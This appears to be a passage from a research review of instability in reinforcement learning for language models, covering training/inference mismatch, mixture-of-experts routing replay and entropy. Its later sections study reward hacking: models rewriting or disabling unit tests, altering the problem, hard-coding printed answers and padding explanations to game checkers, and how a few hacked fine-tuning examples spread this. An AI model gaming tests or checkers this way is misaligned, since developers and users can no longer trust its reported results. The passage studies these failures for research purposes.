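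In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The model generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in the sampling program, and the researchers then ran the resulting 20 million tokens through the training program. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

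One remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the sampling program used for each token and makes the training program use the same ones. The training program still calculates how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router can keep learning. Replay halved the KL divergence, to nearly the level of the dense model, and slowed training by about 3%.

The table shows the runs with ordinary GRPO and the matching runs with replay. Scores are the best that each run reached, in percent.

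| Model and task | Collapse of ordinary GRPO | Best score, ordinary GRPO | Best score, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, mathematics, 8 updates per batch | Step 120 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
| Same model and task, 1 update per batch | Step 60 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics, 1 update per batch | Step 105 | 61.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | Step 90 | 31.8 | 38.6 |
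| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned, mathematics | Step 100 | 23.6 | 26.4 |

None of the runs with replay collapsed. In two of the runs without it, the best average score came only five steps before the collapse, so developers could not have used a plateau as a warning. The mismatch between the programs would have been a better one. When the run that collapsed at step 60 did so, the programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 for more than 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%.

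Ma and colleagues also tested truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of its two probabilities, capped here at 2. This kept the base model from collapsing but only delayed the fine-tuned model's collapse from step 60 to step 105. Replay worked better in both cases, probably because it removes a source of the error, while the correction can only reweight rollouts that already contain it. However, the mathematics runs on the Qwen model lasted at most 180 steps, too few to show that replay keeps a policy stable for thousands.

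Training runs may also be harder to recover when the model is a mixture of experts. Khatri and colleagues tried GSPO, a loss that uses one importance ratio for a whole response instead of one for each token. It reached a higher asymptote than DAPO, but on several occasions GSPO runs diverged midway and performance suddenly dropped. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the run recovered after being restarted from an earlier stable checkpoint. With Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, the instability returned even after repeated restarts. The researchers looked for a bug and found none.

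A successful restart suggests that an unlucky series of updates caused the drop, while repeated failure suggests a persistent problem in the checkpoint or set-up. Mismatched routing is an obvious possible cause, but Khatri and colleagues did not test routing replay on Scout. GSPO does not always fail on mixture-of-experts models. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it completed 180 steps without collapsing and reached 66.8%, far above ordinary GRPO. Adding routing replay raised this to 69.0%.

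### A mismatch that grows

Zhang and colleagues found that mismatch grew during a run, whereas it should stay about the same size if it were only rounding noise. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a dense model of 4 billion parameters, on about 13,000 mathematics problems. At around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed just as the mismatch began to surge. The gradient had also been growing, although one would expect it to shrink as the policy fits its training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise made up a growing share of the gradient.

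When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, the mismatch stayed low. Arithmetic precision alone does not easily explain this, because a smaller learning rate does not change how the programs round. They suggest that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects, but they did not test this directly.

They also give a more general argument for smaller updates. To a good approximation, the expected progress from one update is proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from random noise is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore reduces progress tenfold but damage a hundredfold. The argument is weaker if the mismatch consistently pushes the gradient in a wrong direction, because most of that harm shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate. The policy then still goes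 wrong in the same way, but more slowly.

The slower run was still improving at around step 1,500, five times as far as the first run got. This alone doesn't rule out that collapse was only delayed, because if collapse depended only on the learning rates summed over all steps, the slower run wouldn't collapse until about step 3,000.

A low learning rate from the start wastes time, so Zhang and colleagues kept the normal rate at first and then halved it at regular intervals until it reached a tenth of its original value. They based the interval on an earlier jump in response length. At around step 110, the average response had grown from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only postponed it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, responses lengthened at around step 90,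 and an interval of 160 steps worked best. In both cases, the best interval was about 1.8 times the step at which responses lengthened, but two models are too few to establish a general rule.

Other remedies were less reliable. Switching to a more precise number format did not prevent the collapse. Of the corrections to the importance ratio, only truncated importance sampling for individual tokens prevented it, and most of the others led to a more complete collapse than using no correction. But a falling learning rate is not essential, since the longest ScaleRL run kept its rate constant after a brief warm-up and remained stable for 7,400 steps.

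The number of passes through the data does not seem to determine when the policy collapses. In the original run, 300 steps amounted to about one and a half passes. When Zhang and colleagues used a quarter of the problems, the policy went through them four times as fast but collapsed later. With only 2.5% of the problems, the policy was still improving after 300 steps, or nearly 60 passes. This makes it unlikely that memorising the training problems caused the collapse.

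### Training without the mismatch

Mismatch and collapse occur together in these experiments, but mismatch could be a by-product of a policy that is failing for some other reason. The zero-mismatch experiments test this by removing the mismatch. The researchers built a sampling program, VeXact, that uses the same model code as the training program and always adds numbers in the same order. Both programs then give exactly the same probabilities, though the process is somewhat slower.

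The first experiment used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that uses each batch for one update and needs no importance ratio. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B with an ordinary sampling program went well until step 280. Training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. A second run, which differed only in using VeXact as the sampling program, continued to improve and reached a reward of 0.753 in training and 0.534 in validation.

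The ordinary run that recomputed π_old, using GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, fell from a training reward of about 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, fell again after step 1,610 and was close to zero after step 1,665. The run that took π_old from the sampling program declined only once, also to about 0.40. The run with VeXact held steady at around 0.93. The researchers repeated the experiment with two more random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model, and the version without mismatch was more stable each time.

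This is strong evidence that mismatch can cause collapse by itself, at least in mathematics, the only subject tested. The steady run stayed at high reward while comparable runs failed, so continued training at a high, flat reward is not enough to make the reward fall. The flat curve doesn't show whether the policy's responses changed in other ways, as they did in the one-problem experiments.

The recomputed run would have been hard to diagnose from the usual measurements. The estimated KL divergence between the current and old policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. This is probably because both sets of probabilities came from the training program, so comparing them could not show how they differed from the sampling program's probabilities. That mismatch was biasing the updates, especially for tokens with a negative advantage.

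Taking π_old from the sampling program corrects the ratio, but the update still improves the policy as it exists in the training program, while the rollouts come from the policy as it exists in the sampling program. In a short test on grade-school mathematics, the probabilities of 17.3% of earlier tokens did not move in the direction indicated by their advantages after an update. With VeXact, the probabilities of all tokens moved in the right direction.

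Capping each token's correction and discarding whole responses whose total mismatch was too high gave nearly the same stability. The researchers could tell that this combination worked well by comparing it with a run without mismatch. A developer without such a run has to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

The zero-mismatch results also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the learning rate matters. Rounding causes the initial mismatch, and the size of the updates may determine whether it stays harmless or grows. Running VeXact at several learning rates would test this. If large updates still caused a collapse with no mismatch, the optimisation itself would be unstable, and the mismatch would be only one possible trigger for the collapse.

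### Policies that lose their variety

Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, because training makes successful responses more common and others rarer. When a policy chooses between two approaches to a problem, the entropy of that choice is 0.69 if it picks each half the time and 0.06 if it picks one 99% of the time.

GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts of the same prompt, and these can shrink if the policy settles on a single approach to each problem. The rollouts then tend to succeed or fail together, so more prompts become saturated. If the approach fails, the policy can't discover that another would have worked, because it no longer tries any others.

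The process reinforces itself because rare approaches seldom appear among the rollouts and so earn little reinforcement. Clipping can make this worse, because an upper limit of 1.2 lets one batch raise a token's probability from 1% to only about 1.2%, even if that token began a much better solution. DAPO uses a higher limit, 1.28 in its original version, so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, raising this limit increased the asymptote up to a point, but raising it further lowered the asymptote.

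But falling entropy is a poor predictor of failure. Khatri and colleagues found that entropy on held-out problems fell in all their experiments, across different batch sizes, response lengths, tasks and models. The run with 2,048 rollouts per step did much better on benchmarks throughout than the run with 768, even though their entropy curves were nearly identical.

This comparison is evidence against using entropy to measure progress. Both runs stayed healthy, so it doesn't show that a policy could keep learning with almost no variety left. Where the entropy is lost also matters, because a policy that always solves a problem loses nothing on that problem by abandoning its other approaches.

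In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the entropy of the Qwen base model began to rise steadily after about step 25 with router replay, and the run succeeded. Without replay, entropy rose later and fluctuated heavily. In the healthy ScaleRL runs, by contrast, entropy fell. Lowering the learning rate preserved more entropy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that unstable updates cause some of the loss of variety. No experiment here isolates falling entropy as the cause of a collapse in the way that VeXact isolates mismatch.

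Entropy can also rise out of control. The sampling program may draw a garbled token that had a very low probability, in a response that still ends with the right answer. Every token in the response shares the positive advantage, so the update makes the garbled token more likely. Later rollouts contain more such tokens, and further updates reinforce them. Long responses increase the risk because each additional token is another chance to start the process. One safeguard is to discard a response if any token's probability differs too much between the sampling and training programs. Another is to discard responses whose entropy is far above the batch average.

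### Reward pressure or faulty machinery

Most of the evidence suggests that faults in the training system cause these collapses. In the zero-mismatch experiments, runs with and without mismatch used the same reward, data and starting model, but only those with mismatch collapsed. Many collapses also came too early to be effects of training on a plateau. The mixture-of-experts runs failed between steps 60 and 120, and the 4-billion-parameter model failed at around step 300. These failures also differ from reward hacking because the policy gets worse at earning even the proxy reward.

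The faults build up over time, and the reward may contribute indirectly. If longer reasoning solves more problems, rewarding correct answers encourages longer responses, which accumulate more mismatch and are more likely to hit the length limit. A developer who fixes the numerical errors may therefore still need to control response length.

The reward can also cause a collapse more directly. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studies rewards that encourage shorter reasoning. A run counts as collapsed if responses fall below 500 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. Every version with a non-zero coefficient on its length penalty eventually collapsed, and larger coefficients tended to bring the collapse on sooner.

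The researchers also tried setting the coefficient to zero, so that only correct answers earned the reward. One run kept an accuracy of 84.4% and used 59% fewer tokens by step 1,200, but another, which started from a different initialisation, collapsed midway. The collapses with a penalty are to be expected, since the reward favours brevity and very short responses are an extreme way to achieve it. The difference between the two zero-coefficient runs shows that chance still has a large influence.

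A collapse in reward can also make a policy seem to have forgotten more than it has. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) examines models trained to call external software over several turns. As training continued, the models began to confuse the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn, and fragments of these markers appeared in ordinary text. Performance collapsed because the software could no longer read the calls, but the models had not fully lost the underlying skill.

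Many collapsed runs turned out to have stopped well short of their limits once the training setup was fixed. The fine-tuned Qwen model reached 62.2% before it collapsed at step 60, but with router replay it reached 71.8% at step 165. NVIDIA's first run also declined, then began to improve again after the researchers reset the optimiser and reference policy, although this does not identify the fault. In each of these cases, treating the best score before the collapse as the model's ceiling would have underestimated what it could reach.

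## Reward hacking that starts when honest progress stops

During reward hacking, the proxy reward stays high or rises while the true reward stalls or falls. The run therefore looks healthier than one that collapses, in which even the proxy reward falls. In some experiments, the hacking began at about the point where the policy stopped improving at the real task. If the plateau caused the hacking, it would be risky to keep training after the true reward flattens.

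### Early experiments with learned rewards

The best-known early measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. A policy was then trained against one of the proxies while the gold model scored its progress.

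The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the gains wear off sooner. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting value at 2.72 times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaked at step 1,000, the formula implies that the policy would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700.

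Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in the proxy is real (half, if the true reward and the noise have equal variance). The true reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A judge that overrates every response by the same amount can't explain the fall either, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, because a constant bias only shifts the curve. For the true reward to fall, the policy must be finding responses that the proxy overrates more than other responses.

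Later work has found the same shape elsewhere and added a limit from the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to methods that learn directly from preferences without training a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

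√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy may use up. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the initial policy brings no more real improvement. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million increases √log M by only about 9%.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also extends these measurements to tasks where a language model grades responses against a list of criteria. It compares the training judge's scores with the unanimous verdicts of three stronger models. The three models together are a better reference than the training judge, but they still make mistakes.

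A learned reward model usually has no maximum score, so the policy can always gain by exaggerating whatever that model overrates. With a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, the policy has nothing left to gain on problems it always solves, so the pressure to exploit the checker should come mainly from problems it can't solve.

### An arithmetic task with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task in which both rewards are easy to compute. The policy receives some numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. The problem is in one Python file and the test is in another. The policy returns edited versions of both, so it can change the problem or the test as well as fill in the answer.

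The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if a separate program confirms that the expression solves the original problem. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. Training used GRPO with 8 rollouts per prompt and rewarded only a passing test and correct formatting.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight Llama and Qwen models, each with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, without any preparation for the task. Six improved at the arithmetic and did not learn to hack. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, began to hack at about the time their true reward levelled off.

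By the end of training, about 60% of the 3-billion-parameter model's responses were hacks. These hacks always altered the problem, never the test. In one response, the model tried several expressions, failed to reach the target, and then changed the problem to fit an answer it could compute. This fits the idea that the policy hacks when honest attempts fail, but one response can't show why the hacking spread.

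The six resistant models show that an open loophole isn't enough to make a model hack. The research group EleutherAI found something similar in *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack only very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

### A few hacked examples before training

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on solutions from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the filter checked only the proxy reward, so about 1.2% of the remaining solutions (fewer than 200) were hacks.

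The researchers fine-tuned the six formerly resistant models on this data and then trained them as before. The models almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned to do so within 100 steps.

| Model | Trained directly | After fine-tuning on 1.2% hacks | True reward when hacking took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Hacked | – | Levelled off |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Hacked | – | Levelled off |
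| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Did not hack | Peaked at 80–90% hacks | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not hack | Peaked at 80–90% hacks | Fell |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Did not hack | No sustained hacking | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not hack | Under 20% hacks | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Did not hack | Under 20% hacks | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Did not hack | Close to zero | – |

In the two models with the most hacking, the true reward fell as hacks replaced correct solutions, without leveling off first. When Khalifa and colleagues tested these models on their single most likely response instead of random samples, more than 96% were hacks. The form of the hack had changed too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had done, and almost never altered the problem.

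A control experiment shows that the hacked examples in the fine-tuning data caused the hacking. The researchers removed those examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again with the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared for that model. So the model could still have improved honestly when it switched to hacking in the contaminated run.

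The share of hacked examples also affected the timing. Khalifa and colleagues prepared three versions of each of three small models, using 2,000 examples per version, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking always rose most slowly in the 5% versions. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three versions eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80%, so the share affected only the speed. In the two Qwen models, the 5% versions also levelled off at lower rates, about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% for the others.

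Whether larger models are more vulnerable is less clear. In the main experiment, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters hacked most, but Khalifa and colleagues trained them with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. They updated all the weights of the smaller models. The difference in hacking could come from size, training method, or both.

The hacking carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still only 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models mostly wrote code that fitted the visible examples, instead of tampering with the test as they had in training. Another language model identified these hacks,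 and it agreed reasonably but not perfectly with human judges.

### Failed hacks, honest attempts and successful hacks

Hacking was initially rare in Countdown-Code, whereas the two models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tried to hack from the first step but did it badly. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a collection of interview-style exercises. A response earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the tests, though the prompt never suggested it.

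Each training step used 16 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Wu and Tang saw training go through three phases, in the same order for both models across five random seeds.

| Steps | What the policy mostly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Rewrote the tests, but included checks that its own code failed | Low reward |
| About 10 to 25 | Tried to solve the problems | A few successes |
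| After about 25 | Rewrote the tests so that they always passed | High reward without solving the problems |

At the end of training, Wu and Tang gave the policies unseen problems and let them edit the tests. Phi hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. They also measured honest performance by removing access to the tests. Phi then solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without access. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%. The policies kept much more of their skill on other benchmarks. Phi solved 57.3% of HumanEval, compared with 68.2% for the version trained without access.

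Wu and Tang suggest that the policy learned more about what passes from its honest attempts in the second phase, which then helped it write a better hack. That is possible, but the hack could also have a simpler explanation. Once the policy happens to sample a rewrite that passes, GRPO makes that rewrite more common, whether or not the policy learned anything from the honest attempts.

Another experiment tested more directly whether a shortage of honest reward caused the return to hacking. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving problems honestly and never went back to hacking. Llama solved fewer of them and returned to hacking.

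Changing the difficulty also changes the problems, so their second test is more informative. They kept the easier problems but limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts per step. Lower limits shortened the honest phase in both models and made successful hacking start earlier. Even Phi, which had stayed honest on these problems, started hacking. The problems and the loophole were the same, so the difference came from how strongly training reinforced honest solutions.

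This is the best evidence that weaker reinforcement of honest work can cause hacking, but it doesn't quite show that a plateau can. Hacking returned at around step 25, when honest reward was scarce but the policies had barely begun to learn. The versions without access to the tests ended up solving far more problems, so the policies hadn't reached the limit of what they could learn.

### One hack among sixteen rollouts

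The group-relative advantage explains why a hack can spread easily on an unsolved problem. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the policy writes 16 rollouts for a problem and exactly one is a successful hack. The reward is 1 for any rollout that passes and 0 otherwise.

| Honest successes | Failures | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each honest success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
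| 0 | 15 | +3.87 | – | −0.26 |
| 3 | 12 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 8 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 14 | 1 | +0.26 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first row, no honest attempt solves the problem, and the hack gets the same +3.87 advantage as any lone success. The update makes the hack more likely and the other attempts less likely, including honest ones that were nearly right.

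When the policy already solves a problem, a hack gets no more advantage than an honest answer. In the last row, the policy solves the problem honestly 15 times and hacks it once. All 16 rewards are equal, so the hack gets no advantage. In the row above, one rollout fails, and the hack and the 14 honest successes each get an advantage of +0.26.

A pass rate that plateaus at 0.6 can be more dangerous than one that plateaus at 1. If the policy always solves 60% of its problems and never solves the rest, the curve can stay flat until the policy samples a hack on one of the unsolved problems. No honest attempt at that problem succeeds, so training reinforces only the hack. This can't happen when the policy solves every problem honestly, because no unsolved problems remain.

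The first hack can take a long time to appear. If each rollout on an unsolved problem has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a successful hack, and each step includes 16 such problems, as it could in Wu and Tang's set-up, a group with a hack appears about once every four steps. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, such a group appears about once every 390 steps.

Some techniques that help runs keep improving past a plateau could make reward hacking worse. Dropping nearly solved problems, as ScaleRL does, leaves a larger share of unsolved ones. Filters that remove saturated prompts still keep a group with 15 failures and one rewarded hack. Training then concentrates on the problems where a hack competes with the fewest rewarded honest answers, including any problems with a wrong answer key.

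The example simplifies the solved case. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, a hack that always works still has a small advantage, with an expected reward of 1 rather than 0.9. On an unsolved problem, where honest attempts get a reward of 0, the advantage is 1. A hack may also be shorter than an honest solution, which would matter if the reward included a length penalty.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general version of the argument. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. In an idealised model of training without sampling noise, the log-odds of q change at the rate

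p(1 − p) × [leakage + hack bias]

The leakage term, which can be positive or negative, measures whether learning to write correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The hack bias is never negative and grows with q. With the bracket held fixed, the rate is 24 times as high at an acceptance rate of 0.6 as at 0.99, and it is zero when the checker accepts everything.

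A small example shows why honest successes on a problem help protect it from hacking. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one correct, one hacked and one wrong, and the policy can adjust their probabilities separately. The bracket then equals 2q − 1, where q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The ratio of hacks to correct answers therefore grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses. If the policy answers correctly half the time and hacks 1% of the time, the ratio shrinks. If the policy almost never solves the problem honestly, nearly every accepted response is a hack, so q is close to 1 and the ratio grows.

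A language model doesn't learn each problem separately, so a hack reinforced on unsolved problems can spread to solved ones. This seems to have happened in Wu and Tang's runs and the contaminated Countdown-Code runs, where the policies abandoned problems they could have solved.

The penalty experiments in Countdown-Code also show that the spread of hacking depends on more than unsolved problems. Khalifa and colleagues detected hacks during training and reduced their reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. If a group contains one hack and seven failures, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as it usually does, the hack still gets an advantage of +2.65 whatever the penalty. The penalty matters only in groups that also contain an honest success. With four honest successes, one hack at 0.75 and three failures, each honest success gets +0.87 and the hack +0.33. Yet the penalties kept hacking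 below 20%, and the true reward recovered. Competition between hacks and honest solutions on partly solved problems must therefore strongly influence whether hacking spreads.

### A plateau at full reward

A separate experiment comes close to testing the solved half of the example. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions made by access-control rules, which allow or block requests. A program could identify exactly which facts led to each decision, so the researchers could compute the true quality of every explanation.

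One training reward checked only whether the model named the right decision. The model already did this nearly every time, so the reward reached 1.000 almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. Worse explanations would not have raised or lowered the reward. The true quality of the explanations on unseen rules went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change smaller than the margin of error.

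Another reward measured whether the facts cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. It didn't penalise irrelevant facts, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. The proxy reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. The proxy gave partial credit, so adding facts could raise the reward even when the explanation already named the right decision.

The padding also began while honest progress was still possible. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same model on the exact reward, its true score rose to an average of 0.871 across two runs. The model trained on the flawed reward could have improved the same way, but adding facts was evidently easier to learn. The runs lasted only 150 steps, so they don't rule out slower changes at full reward, such as the nonsense that appeared after about 1,400 steps in the one-problem experiment.

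### Does the plateau cause the hacking?

In the two Countdown-Code models that learned to hack without preparation, hacking and the plateau in true reward began together. Two models is a small sample, and the plotted hacking rates are rolling averages, which blur the exact timing. Even a precise match would have several possible explanations.

Hacking can produce the plateau. A hacked rollout earns no true reward, so the true reward can level off while the policy is still getting better at honest work. Suppose honest attempts succeed 50% of the time at first and 62.5% of the time later, while hacks grow from none to 20% of all rollouts. The true reward is 0.5 at both points, because 62.5% of the remaining 80% is 50%. A developer would see a flat curve and might conclude that honest progress had stopped before the hacking began. Measuring the success rate among honest rollouts alone would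 help, although that rate would overstate the policy's improvement if it hacks mainly on the hardest problems.

Hacking and the end of honest progress may also coincide by chance. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a run in which signs that the model could judge whether its own answer was correct appeared at about step 27, signs that it recognised the proxy at about step 47, reasoning about an exploit at about step 103, and sustained hacking at around step 164. If a policy needs that long to learn how to hack, and honest training happens to level off after a similar number of steps, the two will coincide without either causing the other.

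The unsolved-problem example also gives no reason to expect hacking to start suddenly at the plateau. There are usually more unsolved problems early in training than later, so a hack has at least as many chances to receive a large advantage then. While the policy is improving, many updates reinforce new honest solutions. As those become rare at the plateau, hacks can make up a larger share of what training reinforces. Wu and Tang's limit on correct rollouts supports this account, because weakening honest reinforcement was enough to make hacking start earlier. A stronger test would be to let a policy reach its honest plateau with the loophole closed, and then open it.

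In the contaminated Countdown-Code runs, hacking took over in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while the model still had honest progress to make, so hacking doesn't require a plateau. The timing can depend on how often the policy hacks at the start, how hard the problems are and how strongly training reinforces honest answers. It also depends on chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines hacking onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks, and reports that onset varied even between runs with the same recipe.

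A developer can't settle the question from the proxy reward alone. Moya and colleagues prove that if the only information about correctness comes from the flawed checker, the complete record of a run, including every response, reward and gradient, can't in general reveal hacks. The same record would arise if every accepted response were correct. The experiments above could show when hacking started only because they had a second measure of success that the policy never trained on.

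## What determines when reward hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues measured the onset of reward hacking in 325 runs with 33 different recipes. They defined onset as the point when hacks first make up at least half of the rollouts. If training time alone caused reward hacking, it would eventually take over every long run with a loophole, and stopping early would be the only defence.

### Identical runs, different onsets

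Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard LeetCode problems. In 305 runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function. If the policy wrote its own run_tests(), it could pass that test instead of the real one. In the other 20 runs, the checker accepted any program that passed the examples printed in the prompt, so the policy could write those answers into its code. Either way, a hack earned the same reward as a correct solution.

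The run_tests() experiments count any attempt to rig the test as a hack, even if the attempt fails or the program is correct. Onset is therefore the point at which half of the rollouts contain such an attempt, even if some of them earn no reward or would have earned it without the rigging.

A single run is a poor guide to when hacking will start under a given recipe, because runs with the same recipe often reached onset at quite different times. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times on the larger model, then repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. These predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for a recipe that left the most hack-prone problems until last.

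One of the eight recipes, which used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵, had a prediction error of exactly zero. When a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset, so the zero most likely means none of the ten runs reached onset. A step at a lower learning rate changes the policy less, so steps are a poor unit of training time.

### Initial hacking rate, rollouts and problem order

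Deng and colleagues found that some policies that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach onset than policies that hacked less. This may be because policies also differ in how often they solve problems honestly, and honest successes compete with hacks for reinforcement.

An initially rare shortcut can overtake a more common one. In the runs where passing the printed examples was enough, the policy at first passed them mostly with genuine but faulty attempts. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate.

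More rollouts per prompt could make reward hacking start earlier. Suppose the policy hacks an unsolved problem in 0.1% of rollouts, on average. The chance of at least one hack among N rollouts is 1 − 0.999^N, or 1.6% for 16 rollouts and 6.2% for 64. A lone hack among more failures also gets a larger advantage, but the update averages over more rollouts, so each one has less weight.

| Rollouts per prompt | Chance of at least one hack | Advantage of a lone hack | Advantage divided by number of rollouts | Average push towards the hack, relative to 16 rollouts |
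|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | +3.87 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 3.2% | +5.57 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 6.2% | +7.94 | 0.12 | 2.0 |

By this calculation, using four times as many rollouts doubles the average push towards the hack at each step but halves the push per rollout. Hacking could therefore begin after fewer steps but more total computation. The same arithmetic applies to a rare honest solution.

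The order of the problems mattered too. When training moved from easy problems to hard ones, as it often does, reward hacking took over earlier than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where correct solutions are too rare to compete much with hacks.

Part of the effect may come from how onset is measured. The hacking rate at each step covers only the problems in that step's batch. If the policy hacks hard problems more often, the measured rate will rise when the hard problems appear, even if the policy hasn't changed.

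### Simulating a run before training

Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack to predict the onset of reward hacking without training the model. For each problem, it stores only the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or anything else, and it doesn't represent the model's weights. The initial probabilities come from sampling the untrained policy up to 1,024 times per problem.

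At each simulated step, SimHack takes the next problems in the recipe's order and draws imaginary rollouts according to their probabilities. It scores these rollouts relative to others on the same problem, much as GRPO does, then updates the probabilities for every problem. Leaving out a term for momentum, the update is

Δ_new = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

Each problem has one Δ for correct answers and one for hacks. Δ is the change in the log-odds of that behaviour, relative to "anything else", since the start of training. The learning rate is η, b is the new push from the current batch, and A strengthens or weakens the changes already made. Both A and b depend on all the problems in the batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. SimHack estimates the strength of these links between problems from records of real runs.

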